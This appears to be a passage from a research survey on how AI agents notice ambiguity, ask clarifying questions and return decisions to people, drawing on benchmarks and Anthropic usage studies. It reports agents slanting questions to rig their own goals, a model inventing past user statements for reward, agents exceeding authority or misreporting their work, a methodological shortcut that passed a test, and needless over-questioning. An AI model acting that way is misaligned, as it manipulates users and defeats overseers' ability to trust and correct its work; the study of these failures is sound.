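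This protection fails if the wording changes the answer and the agent does not correct for it. Suppose a slanted question leads a fifth of the managers who care most about patients to choose the clinic, so that the clinic gets 60% of the answers. If the agent accepts each answer as true, its average estimate for the clinic also rises to 60%, and an agent that gains from that goal would prefer the slanted question.

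The wording of a question affects how people answer it. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) changed only the question that accompanied each comparison, and people's choices moved towards the preference model that the question favoured. The aim was to make the answers easier to learn from, but an agent could use the same technique for its own ends. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) had 15 people rate two pairs of prompts for harmfulness on a 100-point scale. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, yet their average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs. With so few people and prompts, the size of that effect is very uncertain, and only one of the two differences was statistically significant.

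Li and colleagues looked for a similar effect and didn't find one. People who had talked to GPT-4 made much the same judgements on the test cases as people who had written descriptions. But GPT-4 had no reward that depended on their answers. Bose and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model that did. When its simulated users were cooperative, the model invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulator went along with them. A real manager might object, though perhaps not when tired.

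Armstrong and colleagues propose basing the goal on what a person would have said if the agent had not intervened. They compare this to an instruction in an envelope. An agent that must follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own instruction. But if it must follow what the envelope would have contained if nobody had switched it on, it learns nothing about its goal by tampering with the envelope. It is difficult to work out what would have happened, and to define terms such as "asking" precisely enough for an agent to follow.

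The proposal also conflicts with people's need to revise the question as they learn. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A hospital that wants to keep that freedom can still limit the agent's influence by deciding in advance who answers which questions, and by having someone other than the agent word any question that would change the goal. The manager should also be able to raise subjects the agent has not asked about, since an agent that benefits from ignorance may stay silent.

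## How well do language-model agents notice ambiguity and ask about it?

Rules for picking the best question are useful only to an agent that has noticed something is missing. Early work on language left out that step. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Rao and Daumé ranked possible clarifying questions by the expected value of their answers, but they assumed a question was wanted. In 2020, Min and colleagues found that more than half the questions in a large public collection had several plausible answers. Su and Cardie (2026) recount in *Knowing but Not Showing* that by 2023, other researchers had found that chatbots such as ChatGPT often failed to ask about ambiguous queries unless they were prompted to.

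The way companies train models on human preferences may be part of the explanation. A rater typically compares two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Zhang, Knox and Choi argued in 2024 that this discourages questions because the rater doesn't see how the conversation would continue. Suppose a hospital manager asks how many patients missed appointments in March, and the figure depends on whether late cancellations count. A reply that guesses the definition has a 70% chance of being right, and a right answer is worth 10, so the guess is worth 7 on average. A clarifying question is worth nothing by itself but leads to a right answer, worth 9 after the extra trouble. A rater would prefer the question only if they could see the next exchange. Zhang, Knox and Choi therefore simulated the later turns and based the preference on how they turned out.

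To handle an incomplete request well, an agent has to notice the gap, decide to ask, ask about something that matters, and use the answer. A model can do one of these well and another badly, so its overall success rate doesn't show where it fails.

### Noticing the gap

Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who was the president?", for instance, has no single answer without a year. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly labelled 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When given only the questions, the models typically included an answer in more than 95% of their replies. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so for at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

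The experiment probably exaggerates the gap between recognising ambiguity and asking about it. Most models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that labelled every question ambiguous would have got all 575 ambiguous ones right. The instructions in the second test were to give an answer, which discourages clarifying questions. The models were also old; the newest were from the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generations.

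When the models were given relevant Wikipedia passages, they answered more accurately but asked for clarification even less often. The passages didn't help them recognise ambiguous questions, and seemed to act mainly as a sign that an answer existed. This result may matter more for agents than the previous one, because an agent reads many files before it acts and a plausible file could have the same effect.

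People constantly leave ambiguities unresolved, and doing so isn't always a mistake. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) examined about 100 dialogues in which one person told another what to build in Minecraft, a block-building game. The builders hardly ever asked what an ambiguous "that" referred to. Instead, they asked about the task, such as whether a pattern would repeat, or placed some blocks and asked "like that?". Language models asked more about ambiguous words and less about the task. In one dialogue, the human builder guessed what "the same thing on the other side" meant and had to redo a lot of work, whereas a model given the same instruction asked whether to mirror the blocks. Guessing first is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, as it is with blocks, but not when it can't be undone, as when a hospital sends a letter to a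 patient.

### Deciding to ask

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can tell when to act and when to stop, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes one of them faulty, such as a missing detail, a contradictory instruction or a broken tool. The agent should complete the sound task and stop on the faulty one, either by refusing or by asking. It must handle both tasks correctly to get the pair right, so an agent that always acts or always stops gets none right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

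Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, got 59.5% of the pairs right, where each pair is a sound and a faulty version of the same task. On average, the models acted correctly on 80.6% of the sound tasks but stopped on only 59.1% of the faulty ones. The best score was 69.4% when the request lacked a detail and 53.3% when the action was ambiguous. A model that completed the sound version of a task was, if anything, slightly less likely to stop on the faulty version.

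According to the value-of-information rule, an agent should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more harm. These models showed little sign of this. Judging by their final messages, they refused or asked on 63% of the faulty tasks that involved changing something, such as sending an email, and on 62% of those that only required a report. Seven models also stopped too late, cancelling a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

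Liu and colleagues' test has only two outcomes, and an agent that takes the action fails, with no credit for stating its doubts or assumptions. *AgentHabit* (2026) distinguishes more finely between agents that ask and wait, ask while carrying on, state their assumptions, hide them, and silently leave out part of the work.

More recent models vary widely on tasks that call for clarification. *NFTBench* (2026) tests agents on 213 tasks involving NFTs, which are digital records of ownership. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash each succeeded on 194 tasks overall. On the 13 that called for clarification, Opus succeeded on 11 and DeepSeek on 6. In the synthetic part, ten of the 15 models solved at most three of the ten clarification tasks, although twelve solved more than 70% of the tasks they could complete without asking. These samples are small, but they indicate that some current models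 can recognise when to ask.

### Asking about what matters

An agent may ask plenty of questions and still miss the facts its decision depends on. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured this in *From Questions to Decisions* with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as assigning nurses to shifts or vehicles to passengers. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records. An operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that the records lack, for example that vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 instead of 11:40. The agent can ask questions, run optimisation software and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice.

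Each plan has a loss. The loss is 1 if the plan is infeasible, meaning that nobody could carry it out under the true conditions. Otherwise, it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one, up to 1. The value of learning a fact *h* is its regret:

Regret(*h*) = min over plans *x* of max [loss of *x* if *h* is false, loss of *x* if *h* is true]

An agent that doesn't know the fact must choose one plan for both cases, so the regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan. Like the value of information, it is zero if the same plan is best in both cases, but calculating it doesn't require probabilities. In a task about blending sweets, the price of maltose changes the best recipe, but the price of glucose syrup doesn't. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the agent doesn't need to ask about it because the same recipe is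 still best.

The researchers added look-alikes, facts that sound as important as the decisive ones but don't change the best plan. One example is that vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. An agent that asks about everything should uncover both kinds at the same rate, while an agent that works out what its plan depends on should uncover a larger share of the decisive facts than of the look-alikes. The table shows the results with a simulated operator.

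| Model | Questions per task | Initial plans infeasible | Decisive facts uncovered | Look-alikes uncovered | Final plans infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% | 58% |

When the agents received every fact at the start, only 5% to 28% of their initial plans were infeasible. Missing information was therefore the main obstacle, although some models also struggled to solve the larger problems.

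The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39% to 52% of the decisive facts and 32% to 41% of the look-alikes, a weak preference for the decisive facts. This preference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but uncovered 37% of the decisive facts and 39% of the look-alikes.

The importance of a missing fact depends on which other facts the agent knows, so an agent can't rank the gaps by considering each one separately. Vehicle 1's early return has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. For a 25-minute limit on each ride, the regret instead rises from 0 to 0.141. Tang and colleagues suggest ranking questions by using the agent's optimisation software to check which missing facts would change the plan.

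The test is harsher than ordinary work because its rules let the operator answer only questions about specific objects. An agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing. A hospital manager would probably answer that question, though perhaps without remembering every exception.

*PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, also found that agents often asked about the wrong things. Of 609 questions, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

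### Using the answer

Pu and colleagues tested how much agents recover on long tasks when they can ask for missing information. They started with tasks that agents could already do, at least partly, and had a language model mark the passages that stated a goal, a constraint, an input or the context. They then removed one or two of these passages and ran agents on each incomplete task several times. They classed the missing information as critical if every run failed, while agents could evidently infer it if every run succeeded. The benchmark has 285 incomplete tasks, and agents can question a simulated user who knows what is missing.

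On 100 tasks that required a range of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every complete version in at least one of three attempts. It solved 47% of the incomplete versions without asking and 78% when it could ask. It asked in only 73% of its runs, which explains some of the remaining shortfall. An AI judge found that agents also misinterpreted the user's response in 8% to 30% of the runs with questions, depending on the model.

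Models differed in how much they gained from each question. On the same tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, yet each solved 32 percentage points more tasks than it did without asking. On coding tasks, Sonnet asked in 11% of its runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. How readily a model asks in one kind of work therefore doesn't reliably predict its behaviour in another.

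Models ask fewer questions when told the user is busy. Across 300 runs, Sonnet asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as waiting to help and 124 when it described the user as very busy. It still kept about two-thirds of the improvement with the busy user. Replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting it, because agents often made a confident wrong assumption.

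### Real and simulated users

Most of these results depend on a language model playing the user. To see how much that matters, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator with the same notes and rules. People often just rejected the plan or gave a hint, and half their replies had 15 characters or fewer, not counting spaces.

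Using a model to simulate the operator made the agent look worse at asking and slightly better at recovering from a mistake. With the same agent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 33% of initial plans were infeasible when people played the operator and 49% when the model did. For final plans, the figures were 8% with people and 6% with the model.

Tang and colleagues then used the human sessions to build a second simulated operator, which omitted the correcting fact 48% of the time, and they used it for their main results. The main conclusion was the same with either simulated operator. On 24 tasks, 14 of DeepSeek's initial plans were infeasible with the ordinary operator and 16 with the new one. The human sessions have limits, since the participants read the facts from notes and the software could show them whether a plan was wrong. A dispatcher who knows the job might explain more, or might not notice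 the mistake.

Other benchmarks probably overstate how well agents recover through conversation, because real users can be much less helpful than simulated ones. Pu and colleagues' simulated user has the missing text and supplies it when a question touches on it. The simulated user in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) also reveals a hidden intention whenever a question matches it. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) quotes a real user who wrote "it got hit with a problem fix it", whereas a simulated user diagnosed faults in the code and prescribed repairs, which was the agent's job. Measurements of whether an agent asks a first question are less affected, because the simulated user hasn't yet replied.

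Simulated users can also mislead an agent. In *PersonaCUABench*, 78% of their answers added details absent from the task, and 9% contradicted it. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14 on average, compared with 0.29 for the others.

### Two ways to get better questions

Researchers have tried to improve asking by changing what training rewards. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe CIGAsk, which adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. The first is for how the model asks. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the question earns

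0.3 × [log *P*(correct answer, with the reply) − log *P*(correct answer, without it)]

The method limits the difference in brackets to between −0.5 and 2. If the user's reply raises the probability from 10% to 50%, the difference is about 1.6 and the reward for the question is 0.48. If the user just repeats the request and the probability stays at 10%, the reward is zero. The copy has to stay frozen because otherwise the reward would change as the model learns. When the researchers used the model being trained instead of the copy, it asked about only 23% of ambiguous requests.

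The second reward is for when the model asks.

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

On a set of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous requests. Its answers scored 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.581 before this training, when it never asked. When trained without the reward for when to ask, the model asked for clarification on only 17% of ambiguous requests. When trained without the reward for how to ask, it still did so on 76%, but its answers after asking were worse. In one example, a request for the "operating loss carryforward amount" omitted the year. A model working only from a prompt asked for "more context", got no new information and gave the wrong figure. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

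As a side effect, the trained model asked needless questions about 26% of the clear requests. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so 100 requests would bring about 14 needed questions and 22 needless ones. The reward table helps explain this. If the model thinks a request has probability *p* of being ambiguous, the average reward is 0.6*p* − 0.3 for asking and −0.3*p* for not asking. Asking therefore has the higher average reward whenever *p* is above one-third, even before counting any improvement in the answer. A company whose users are busy would want a larger penalty for needless questions.

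CIGAsk also asked for clarification on 9.4% of the questions in a general set it had not trained on, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of restraint. But Min and colleagues found that more than half the questions in the collection this set comes from were ambiguous, so the model may have missed many ambiguous questions. The method has other limits. Li and colleagues trained only small models, used a simulated user who knew the true intention, and needed every request labeled as ambiguous or not.

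Deng and colleagues also reward information gain, but warn that if the simulated user reveals the goal in reply to a generic question, the model can earn the reward without learning what to ask. Their simulated user therefore released information only in reply to specific, relevant questions. Across five agents, their method raised task success by 3.7%. Questions that look good were a poor substitute for informative ones. When they trained a small model to ask questions that an AI judge rated highly, average success fell from 15.4% to 13.2%.

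The other approach needs no training. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that low confidence can mean either that the task is hard, which calls for care, or that the request is unclear, which calls for a question. His prompt has the agent separately score its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request at every step. The uncertainty score is 0 if the request is complete, 0.5 if it leaves at least one choice open, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent must ask for clarification if this score is 0.5 or higher.

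Matsnev tested five models on a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half the tasks. He scored them with F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that were needed, and recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which the agent asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the household, Matsnev's method averaged an F1 of 0.68. That was 73% higher than the average with a single confidence number, but only slightly above the 0.67 an agent would get by asking every time. Half the tasks were incomplete, so such an agent would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. In the shop, the method averaged about 0.46. The test also gave the agent the full request as soon as it asked, so it measured whether agents asked but not how well they asked.

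Models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.1 asked on just under half the incomplete household tasks, and 94% of its questions were needed. DeepSeek asked on 93% of them, but only 59% of its questions were needed, and its task success fell from 54% to 23%. Across all five models and five sets of tasks, average success fell only slightly, from 28.6% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to agents using their limited reasoning to judge whether the request was clear, and argues that models should be trained to tell clear requests from unclear ones.

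### Intentions that don't exist yet

Nearly all these tests assume that the user has a correct intention for the agent to uncover. Pu and colleagues restore text they removed, and CIGAsk's reward can't be calculated without a correct answer. Most of the hidden information in Ask2Decide is about the state of the world, such as a closed road or a broken truck, and only 9% changes what the plan should optimise. These are reasonable ways to get a score, but they don't cover cases like a hospital manager who has never considered unequal waits, because the manager has no hidden answer to uncover.

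Requirements often emerge during the work. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) found that 56% of the agent sessions it sampled began with instructions that left out important requirements. It also reports that an agent could have inferred about 52% of the useful later requirements from what it had already seen. Some of the remaining requirements may not have occurred to the user at the start.

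People may find it easier to react to an option than to answer a question about it. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) tests agents on travel and shopping plans and finds that they concentrate on questions about preferences, although people seldom know their own until they have seen what is available. The agents' specifications allowed at most 32% of the plans the user would have accepted. Showing users plans outside the current specification, with the same amount of feedback, raised a combined measure of precision and coverage by 9.7 points with Gemini 3.6 Flash and 11.2 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Showing the hospital manager two draft schedules with different waiting times might raise the issue of fairness better than asking about "success", though the agent would still choose which schedules to show.

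## Which choices do agents in everyday use return to people?

In most tests of clarifying questions, researchers deliberately leave a gap in the request and check whether the agent finds it. In everyday work, the gaps aren't known in advance, so usage records show how often agents stop and what they ask for, but seldom whether they stopped at the right moment. Anthropic published two large studies of such records in 2026, both relying heavily on data from Claude Code, its coding agent.

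### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on Claude Code sessions, which the company can follow from start to finish. It also uses 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command, by agents that customers built on Anthropic's models. The company could not link those calls into sessions, so only the Claude Code records show when an agent stopped and why. To protect privacy, Claude read the data in place of the researchers, rated how complex each task was, and identified why the agent stopped each time.

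In a study of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more often on complex tasks, but the interruption rate rose more slowly. Cosmic, a software company that wrote about the study, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

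Anthropic therefore suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But a complex task also contains more choices. If a simple task leaves two choices open and a complex one leaves ten, an agent that raised the same small fraction of choices in each would ask about five times as often on the complex task. An agent that asked only twice as often would be settling a larger share of the choices itself.

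The table gives the commonest reasons why Claude Code stopped of its own accord.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What it needed from the person |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A decision |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Facts |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The intended result |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
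| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

The 13% in which Claude Code asked what a request meant plainly concern problem formulation, but the 35% in which it offered a choice between approaches are harder to classify. Choosing between two code libraries is a detail of execution, while choosing whether late cancellations count as missed appointments changes the question. Both would appear in the table as a choice between approaches. If a third of those choices changed the question, Claude Code would return part of the problem formulation to people about as often by offering options as by asking what a request meant. When it offers options, however, the agent also decides which ones the person sees.

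Only 5% of people's interruptions changed the requirements of the task. About 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The 5% figure probably understates how often people revise the question, since a user can wait for the agent to finish and ask for the change in the next message.

Anthropic did not test whether Claude stopped at the right moments, and it acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions. Even if Claude asked a question in 16 of 100 turns and 16 turns needed one, those could be entirely different turns. Product features, such as a mode in which Claude proposes a plan before it acts, may also add stops that don't result from the model's judgement. The data come from one company in late 2025 and early 2026, and the Claude Code records are overwhelmingly about software, where people can test the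 result more easily than in most work.

Users supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those with about 750. But interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It notes other possible reasons, including that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

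The figures for customers' agents are less reassuring, with some form of human involvement accompanying 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes identified a human in the process when there was none. People therefore seem least involved during the tasks that leave the most to decide, though they may have decided more before those tasks began.

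### Who makes the planning decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made which decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed every meaningful decision and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. It also classed each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take or what would count as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write or which commands to run). In the average session, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

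Planning in this sense is close to problem formulation, so people seem to keep most of it in ordinary use. But every decision counts equally in the percentages, regardless of its importance. Suppose the hospital manager makes seven of ten planning decisions, such as which clinics and months to include and how much to spend. The agent makes the other three, including the decision not to count late cancellations as missed appointments. The manager's share is 70%, but the agent's decision about cancellations might determine whether the problem appears to be growing or shrinking.

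A classifier that lists decisions from a transcript can also miss some. Gao and Xiao's agents chose whether to measure trading volume in dollars or in shares without being asked to, and a choice like that may appear only in a line of code. The classifier could then label it as execution or overlook it. It also has to attribute each decision to either the user or the agent. If Claude proposes two plans and the user types "the second one", the classifier probably attributes the decision to the user, even if the user didn't compare them.

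Claude took the most actions between user messages when it had also decided what work to do. A typical session had about four prompts, each followed by around ten actions. Claude took about 16 actions per prompt where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight where users made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

Users who knew their subject got more from each instruction. A prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when the user seemed a novice at the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for experts. There was firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novice sessions and in 28% to 33% of sessions with users rated intermediate or higher. Anthropic compared sessions of similar type and value, which rules out some other explanations. However, its ratings of expertise depended partly on how precisely users framed their directions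 and on whether Claude tended to correct the user or the reverse, so a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. The result still fits the idea that framing a request well helps, and the expertise that helped was in the subject of the work, which need not be programming.

### What developers tell their agents

Developers' published guidance leaves the model much of the decision about when to ask. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, agents should fill in details themselves and ask where appropriate. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. In its account of trustworthy agents, Anthropic adds that an agent can act on what users want only if it knows to stop and ask when it is uncertain or about to make a mistake.

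The two companies' guidance differs in emphasis: OpenAI's starts from an agent that makes assumptions and has to limit their consequences, while Anthropic's starts from one that stops to ask. Given a request such as "clean up the customer table", an agent following OpenAI's guidance might archive the old records and leave a note, while one following Anthropic's might ask a question first. Both approaches depend on the agent recognising its own doubt, which agents often fail to do in the benchmarks.

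Claude Code's firmer rules cover operations. According to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry, the agent needs permission to run shell commands, edit files or read files outside the directory where it started, while it asks for clarification "as needed". By default, a user has to approve a one-line edit, but these settings contain no similar rule for changing what counts as success. This is nearly the reverse of the short list of reserved choices suggested earlier for the hospital, where replacing the measure of success was always the manager's decision.

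Users can turn the approvals off, but the alternatives are limited. Michael and Roesner compared five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between burdensome manual approvals and automatic decisions by a language model that they could barely inspect or control, as reported in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026).

Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents, so it benefits if they can work with fewer approvals. Still, its argument is about approving actions, so a regulator could accept it and also require agents to return decisions about changing the goal to people.

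### The price of waiting for people

Anthropic's study of its own workforce makes the strongest case for agents asking people for less input. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked, and it calls human attention the bottleneck for what agents produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports from the study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person's input, so at that rate an hour of agent work takes five hours to finish.

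Agents wait for input after finishing a task as well as after asking a question, so asking fewer questions would remove only part of the delay. As a rough illustration, suppose requests to clarify vague instructions caused 13% of the waiting, their share of stops in the earlier Claude Code data. Without those requests, the five hours would fall to about four and a half. That saving is modest compared with the harm from spending four hours on the wrong problem, but it would be worthwhile if agents nearly always guessed correctly.

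It is also unclear how much the waiting matters. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An agent left idle overnight may not delay anything if nobody needs the result for several days.

According to Hochstein, Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long employees would need to read a week of their agents' output at 250 words a minute. It would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, about two and a half times the number of hours in a week. People in those jobs can't supervise by reading everything, so they depend on agents to bring the right things to their attention.

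One engineer in the study complained that requests from two agents sounded equally urgent, though one was like needing a juice box opened and the other like bleeding from a sliced finger. This is a reason for agents to ask fewer trivial questions, even if the only concern is oversight.

Other figures support the same side. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better models could explain both changes, but the drop in intervention did not prevent better results. Only 0.8% of tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible, which suggests that people could undo most of the agents' wrong guesses if they found them.

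Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as monitoring agents and writing specifications for them. The share of interactive sessions spent on meta-work rose from 10% to 22%. One employee's solution was an agent that sorts requests from other agents. This spares the employee many interruptions, but the sorting agent decides which choices reach them. If it ranks requests by urgency, questions about what the work is for could wait indefinitely, because they rarely look urgent.

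### Failures that usage records miss

Guessing first and correcting later depends on people noticing the wrong guesses. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents, and looked for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user did not expect. They excluded plain inability, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They identified 23 kinds of failure, including exceeding the authority the user had given, misreporting what the agent had done, and running for a long time without making progress.

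The researchers then described these failures to 73 experienced users. Participants thought the failures they considered most severe were also the hardest to notice. Those who had encountered a failure before rated it easier to notice than those who only found it plausible. These ratings weaken the argument from reversibility, but they are opinions about described scenarios, and the researchers did not measure whether people caught real failures.

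Mittal and colleagues used Reddit posts only to find out what kinds of failure exist. Only 4,367 posts described a failure, but that count can't show how common failures are, because people mostly post about striking experiences and the classifier used to search the posts missed about a third of the failures that human readers identified in a test sample.

Some of these failures would look like successes in a usage log. Mittal and colleagues cite research by Pochampally and others on "delegation regret", in which users rated the finished work a success but regretted handing it over because the agent had gone beyond what they meant to authorise. If a hospital's agent reduced missed appointments by telephoning patients' relatives, the manager might be horrified despite the better figures.

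Logs of agent sessions can also miss decisions that people make elsewhere. At Anthropic, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. Wilmers and colleagues suggest another reason is that engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more conversation. A team may decide what to build in a meeting and then give an agent a two-line instruction. A classifier that reads only the session could credit the agent with planning decisions that came from a document the team wrote. Session records may therefore understate people's part in problem formulation as well as overstate it.

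A correct result can hide a change in the question. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report a case from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speed separately, then averages across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the output fell within the permitted error and passed the test.

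The agent had answered a question about one fly, and the scientists found the substitution only when they reviewed how it had worked. They called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". In this test the scientists had a reference answer, so a less typical fly would have exposed the shortcut. New research has no reference answer, and the same shortcut could produce a tidy file with a false result. Anthropic's study of expertise treats passing tests as firm evidence of success, so it could classify a run like this as successful.

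A full record does not make such a review easy either. In an example from Passi and Singh, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. Reading those messages at 250 words a minute would take about 29 minutes.

### Approving operations and approving the outcome

Each permission prompt covers a single operation, but the user usually cares about the combined result. A typical Claude Code session has four user prompts, each followed by ten actions, for a total of about 40. A user could approve all of them without considering whether the agent was solving the right problem.

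Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in the summer of 2026 and then surveyed 115 about how they handle these prompts. People considered how risky and broad an action was, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. They judged mainly from what they could see, such as outputs, logs and file changes, and were less sure what the agent did out of view. Time pressure and trust also affected how closely they looked.

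The researchers warn that an agent should not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may be tired of prompts. They also recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent may do from what the user intended. A hospital manager who lets the agent send messages has not agreed to every message. Refusals are ambiguous too. If the manager rejects a text warning a patient about a fee, the agent might reword it and ask again, although the manager meant that it should not use fees at all. Salerno and colleagues want users to be able to reject an approach as well as an action, so that they can set the limits of the work when they refuse.

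People sometimes approve actions that clearly exceed the task. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on automatic review by a model, and some wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached, and the policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. This suggests that setting limits at the start may not remove the need for later supervision, though a hospital's lawyers might write better policies than the participants did.

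In other cases every operation is acceptable and the outcome is still wrong. In another task at the laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, agents labelled each frame of a video according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air. The agent had to turn the leg's position into a speed, smooth out the noise, apply a cutoff and keep only the frames in which the fly was walking. Ryo, the lead researcher, described an error that can arise when an agent moves data between Python, which numbers the first item in a list 0, and MATLAB, which numbers it 1. An agent that doesn't adjust for the difference shifts every label by one frame.

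The laboratory checked its agents' work afterwards instead of approving each step. Approving each step would have helped little, because a scientist would want the agent to read the file, run the script and save the labels. The code runs without errors and the graph looks plausible. Ryo's quick check is to plot the left and right legs, which should alternate when a fly walks, but they can still alternate after the shift. To catch the error, someone has to compare the labels with the frames they are supposed to describe.

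## When an agent returns a choice, does the person decide it?

An agent can return a choice to the right person and still decide it, because the person may defer to the agent. Researchers can't tell from session logs when this happens. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still decide what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. One way to test this assumption is to change what the agent favours and see whether people's decisions change too. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin did this with 50 professional analysts in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomized trial that Anthropic published in October 2026.

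### The farm programme

The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the members had joined, and the board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or stop it. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but did not define productivity. Each analyst received synthetic records, worked with Claude Code for about an hour, and delivered an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation.

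All the participants had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment changes. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reports in *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026) that 65% had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience. But the participants were new to agriculture, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less.

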